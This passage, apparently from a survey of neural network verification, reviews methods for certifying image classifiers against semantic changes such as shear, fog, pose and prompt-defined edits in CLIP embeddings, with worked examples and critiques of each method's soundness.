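| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The numbers, including the sharp drop for shear, are hard to interpret. An image may lack a certificate only because the verifier ran out of time. The generator also rescales z for each picture, so δ doesn't correspond to a fixed angle or density of fog. A δ of 0.1 can mean a slight shear for one digit and a larger one for another, so we can't tell from the table whether the classifier handles fog better than shear.

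Compared with ordinary training, training on data augmented for shear raised the classifier's accuracy on digits sheared by the generator from 71.6% to 96.5%. It also raised the share of 500 images certified at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. If the same generator supplies both the training and test images, some of this gain may come from learning features specific to that generator.

### Certifying without drawing the picture

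Bounds become very loose when they are computed through a full-size image between the generator and the classifier. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a method that avoids bounding the image. The generator and the classifier share an encoder, which turns a photograph into latent values. The verifier varies the latent values linked to one property, such as the pose of a face, within a distance ε and computes bounds only through the classifier's later layers.

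This let them work with ImageNet classes, chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers, all far beyond the 16-pixel road. They report a "verified error", the share of test images for which they have no proof that the classifier answers correctly. For a network that detects glasses, the verified error under changes of pose was 1% at ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1.0 and 48% at ε = 2.0. For 100 ImageNet classes, it averaged 20% in the narrowest range tested and 94% in the widest.

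The proof does not cover the encoder. If a real face turns by 10° and the encoder also changes the latent values for age or lighting, the new code lies outside the certified set. At deployment, AuditAI has the user encode a new picture and check whether its pose value lies in the range on a specification sheet. But that range is the average of the ranges around many training images, widened by a standard deviation, so a new picture can pass the check without lying in any range that the verifier covered.

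In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) use a related method for changes of pose, viewpoint and occlusion. They add an invertible encoding head to the network under test, so that in principle each latent code corresponds to exactly one input, whereas an ordinary encoder can give two different pictures the same code. The certificate covers a set of latent values, and whether that set matches real changes of pose still depends on the model that defines it.

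### Lines and shares of a line

When only one latent value varies, an exact method becomes practical. A ReLU network is linear between the points where one of its units switches on or off, so it maps a straight line of inputs to a chain of straight segments. The margin is also linear along each segment, so its lowest value is at one end. In the second two-pixel example, the only ReLU switches at u = 0.5. The margins at u = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6, and these three measurements prove that the margin never falls below 0.1.

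Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine (2019) finds these switching points layer by layer. With a generator in front of the classifier, the chain can grow too long to fit in memory. ApproxLine, introduced by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the longer segments exact.

ApproxLine was tested on the line between the encodings of a face photograph and its mirror image. A generator turns points along this line into images of the head at intermediate angles, and a second network checks each 64×64-pixel image for 40 attributes, such as glasses or baldness. For each of the four generators compared, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attribute predictions stayed the same along the whole line.

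Verifiers based on convex sets proved nothing in the same kind of test, because those sets also contain blends of images, as Mohapatra and colleagues described for rotated digits. Here the blends are two faces overlaid on each other.

ApproxLine can also prove lower and upper bounds on the fraction of a line where the classifier's answer stays the same. When Mirman and colleagues moved a face's code in the direction of "moustache", the classifier's answers for 30 attributes didn't change anywhere on the line, and its answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it. These bounds don't come from random samples, so they have no confidence level. They do count every point on the line equally, so if the moustache appears mostly in the last quarter, 83.5% of the line doesn't correspond to 83.5% of moustache sizes. It is also unclear whether the classifier or the generator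 is at fault, since a generator trained on photographs of men may add stubble along with the moustache.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, object to lines between two pictures for this reason. A line between two faces may change the person's gender on the way, and a line between a picture and the same picture turned by 30° may pass through one turned by 90°. Their method, GCERT, retrains the generator to meet two requirements:

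- Independence: moving in one direction changes only one property.
- Continuity: the property changes steadily, with no jumps.

To achieve independence, GCERT calculates how each pixel responds to each latent value and extracts orthogonal directions. A face generator had about 35 such directions, including one that opens the eyes. To achieve continuity, GCERT adds a term to the training loss. It also replaces the final sigmoid with ReLUs, so that the line remains an exact chain of segments. For a fixed number of layers, the computation required then grows polynomially with the width of the network instead of exponentially. GCERT also covers weather and artistic style, with a separate generator for each style.

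As a side effect, the continuity term pulls the picture at the midpoint of the line towards a pixel-by-pixel average of the pictures at the two ends. For a rotated digit, that average is a faint cross rather than a digit at half the angle. The ordinary training loss pulls back towards realistic pictures, and the balance between the two has to be checked.

For geometric changes, Yuan and colleagues sampled 10,000 points between pairs of images and measured the smallest rectangle around the object at each point. All of them stayed within the expected range of angle, position or size. This is good evidence that rotation works as expected, but it covers only the sampled points. They had no comparable ground truth for weather, style or facial expressions, the changes for which a generator is most needed.

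### The real images a generator leaves out

A learned generator may fail to produce some images that occur in reality, such as snow at night if it was trained on daytime pictures. The classifier could fail on all of them and still receive a certificate, so the method is unsound for real snow even if the verifier is sound for the generator. The generator may also produce images that never occur, which makes the method incomplete because a failure on one such image blocks the certificate. The first error is more dangerous. Formula-based methods avoid it by enclosing every image the change can produce, but learned generators offer no such guarantee.

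Taken literally, a certificate over a generator covers almost no real images, because a generator with two inputs produces only a two-dimensional surface of images in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The road generator of Serrano and colleagues ends in a sigmoid, which never quite reaches black or white, so it can't exactly reproduce any image that contains either. They measured a structural similarity of 0.823 between its images and the simulator's, on a scale where 1 means identical. They acknowledge this limitation and call their result correctness "modulo" the generator.

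Wu and colleagues reply with a theorem from earlier work by Wong and Kolter. If training has reduced the generator's loss far enough, then with high probability a real changed image x̃ has latent values z that satisfy

length of z ≤ α
distance between x̃ and the generated image ≤ β

This helps, but the certificates in their table don't use it fully. To cover x̃, a certificate must have δ of at least α and also allow for the remaining distance β. The verifier would therefore have to add a pixel ball of radius β around every generated image, which brings back the difficulty of proving robustness to pixel noise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice and suggest that people inspect the generated changes and the counterexamples.

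An engineer can test the theorem's claim on pairs of photographs kept out of training. If she finds suitable latent values for each of 3,000 random pairs showing the same street in clear weather and in fog, the 3/N rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such pairs lack them. If the classifier also has a certificate that includes β for every clear picture, then it fails on at most 0.1% of the foggy ones, with the same confidence.

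But if the engineer ran the classifier on the 3,000 foggy photographs and found no errors, that would support the same limit without a generator or a proof. The generator is worth using when the engineer wants to reuse it, because one coverage test can serve many classifiers. A direct test needs new photographs each time someone retrains the classifier in response to the last result. The generator can also produce specific failures to examine.

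Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their generator's realism by showing people real and generated chest X-rays. Up to ε = 1.0, viewers picked out the real one about half the time, no better than guessing. From ε = 4.0, they were right more than 70% of the time, so the researchers recommend leaving such ranges off the specification sheet. The viewers were online workers, who may miss what a radiologist would notice. More importantly, the test doesn't measure which real variations the generator leaves out, so a generator that produced the same convincing X-ray every time would pass.

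Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a bounding method to check 1,000 images with an AuditAI certificate against changes in the brightness of the actual pixels, and it classed 96 as open to attack. They take this low rate as a sign that the certificates carry over to pixel changes, but it is also a sign that the certificates don't guarantee robustness to those changes. The true rate may be lower, because a bounding method can't confirm an attack.

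GCERT is sound only if one assumes that the generator can produce every version of the change. Yuan and colleagues try to prove soundness by arguing that if the line missed a real changed image, two different latent points would have to produce the same picture, which continuity rules out. This doesn't follow, because the missing image may have no latent point at all. For example, a generator that never produces night scenes can still give every latent point its own picture.

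They do say that the method doesn't cover changes absent from the training data, and that users can train the generator further on any changes they care about. But this only helps with omissions that somebody has noticed. An engineer who certifies a classifier "for rain" may not know that the generator has never produced images with rain on the lens.

### Changing an embedding with two prompts

Training a separate generator for every change takes a lot of data. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) replaces the generator with two text prompts. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed using vision-language models to reason about vision networks, because formal requirements for vision tasks are hard to write down.

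CLIP, which Yang and colleagues tested, turns a picture into a vector of length 1, called an embedding, and does the same with a prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a gyoza". Its answer is the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the picture's. To describe a change, the user writes a source prompt and a target prompt that differ in one word or phrase, for example by adding "triangular". The method then works as follows:

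1. Take the plane that contains the two prompts' vectors. Let e₁ point along the source prompt and e₂ lie at right angles to it, on the target's side.
2. Split the picture's embedding into a part in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ outside it.
3. Turn the part in the plane to an angle φ and leave the remainder alone.

The changed embedding is

γ(φ) = r (cos φ e₁ + sin φ e₂) + z⊥

The margin of label c over a rival c′ is the dot product of γ(φ) with the difference between their vectors, so it has the form

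m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

A and B come from the part in the plane and C from the remainder. Suppose that A = 0.10, B = −0.20 and C = 0.05, and that the picture starts at φ = 0, where the margin is 0.15. The first two terms combine into a single cosine with amplitude √(0.10² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.224:

m(φ) = 0.224 cos(φ + 63.4°) + 0.05

This reaches zero when the cosine is −0.224, at φ + 63.4° = 102.9°, so the answer holds up to 39.5°. With a thousand labels, the user solves the equation for each of the 999 rivals and takes the smallest positive angle. The solution is exact and needs no grid, Lipschitz constant or verifier. The size of the network doesn't matter because CLIP processes the picture only once.

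Yang and colleagues rescale the angle so that 0 is the original picture and 1 is the target. Their main example is a photograph of gyoza, or Japanese dumplings. As the embedding moves toward "triangular", the answer changes from gyoza to samosa at 0.77. With the target "soft", it changes to dumplings at 0.63, and with "on a plate" it stays gyoza throughout.

It is unclear whether these changes are errors. Gyoza are dumplings, so the second answer is hardly wrong. In the first case, the dataset pictures closest to the end of the path are of samosas, so the path may lead from gyoza to samosa, which would make CLIP's new answer correct. As with the moustache and the beard, the certificate locates the change exactly but can't determine whether it is an error.

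### Comparing the path with pictures

To test the paths, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of pictures that show a gradual change and fitted an arc to their embeddings. They measured the discrepancy as the difference, in percentage points, between the share of the arc on which the original answer holds and the same share for the path under test. The alternative, ExactLine, follows a straight blend here from the first picture to the last. The table gives some of the average discrepancies. In the column "Prompt and picture", a reference picture determines where the path ends.

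| Pictures and change | ExactLine | Prompts only | Prompt and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Caltech101 objects, style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
| Food, colour (generated pictures) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |

The prompts usually did better than ExactLine, often by a wide margin. The version that uses only prompts did not outperform ExactLine in the last three rows, although the paper says its method "consistently" does better. For the viewpoint of aircraft, the closest case here to a map of azimuth, both versions of the method are off by about 27 points.

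ExactLine is also a weak baseline for changes of viewpoint, because its input halfway between two views of a car is the two images overlaid. Both methods find exactly where the classifier's answer changes, so the comparison is about which path is more realistic. It excludes GCERT's learned paths because they need training data.

Yang and colleagues used the vision-language model to rank photographs by their similarity to the prompts and then picked the sequence by hand, so the reference partly follows the direction that the prompts define. They also point out that a discrepancy of zero, which occurs in several of their tests, is weak evidence when the answer never changes along the reference.

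### The misalignment budget

A changed embedding need not belong to any picture. Only the starting point comes from a photograph, so this method is even further from images than AuditAI. Yang and colleagues answer with a budget δ for the distance between the path and the embedding of the real changed picture. The margin can then be off by at most

δ × (distance between the two labels' vectors)

In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.02 shortens the certified range from 39.5° to 34.3°. Between 34.3° and 44.8°, it is uncertain which class scores higher. For some range of angles just past 44.8°, the rival class certainly does.

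The inequality is correct, so the certificate's usefulness depends on δ. If the two labels' vectors are 0.5 apart, a tolerance of 0.02 allows for δ = 0.04. In the triangular gyoza example, the dataset pictures nearest to the end of the path have a similarity of about 0.92 to it, which is a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. Setting δ to 0.4 would raise the tolerance to 0.2, which is more than the starting margin of 0.15, so nothing would be certified. Those pictures show other food rather than this gyoza in a new shape, so 0.4 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a realistic δ could be ten times too large for this example.

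The paper's formal definition of the budget is stricter still, because δ must cover the distance between a picture and its matching text. In CLIP, their cosine similarity is typically only around 0.3, which gives a distance of about 1.2. No certificate is possible with a budget of 1 or more, because the margin can never exceed the distance between the two labels' vectors. The proof only needs δ to cover the distance from the path to the real picture's embedding, which should be much smaller.

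Yang and colleagues didn't measure that distance because, they say, the annotation and calibration required were beyond the scope of the work. Instead, they tried a series of budgets and sampled random embeddings within each one. Certified answers almost never changed. But the theorem already guarantees that they won't change for any embedding within the budget, so the test mainly checks the program. It doesn't show whether real pictures lie within the budget.

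One could estimate δ for a change that a camera can record, such as a car turning, by photographing the car every few degrees, embedding each picture and measuring its distance from the nearest point on the path. The largest distance would be a first estimate of δ, though only for the angles photographed. Trying several wordings of the prompts would show how far the point of change moves when, for example, "three-cornered" replaces "triangular". The paper reports that such rewordings barely move the prompts' vectors, but it doesn't report how they affect the certified ranges.

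For now, the method is better suited to finding which descriptions bring a picture close to another label than to approving a classifier for use. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn against treating the results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical deployment.
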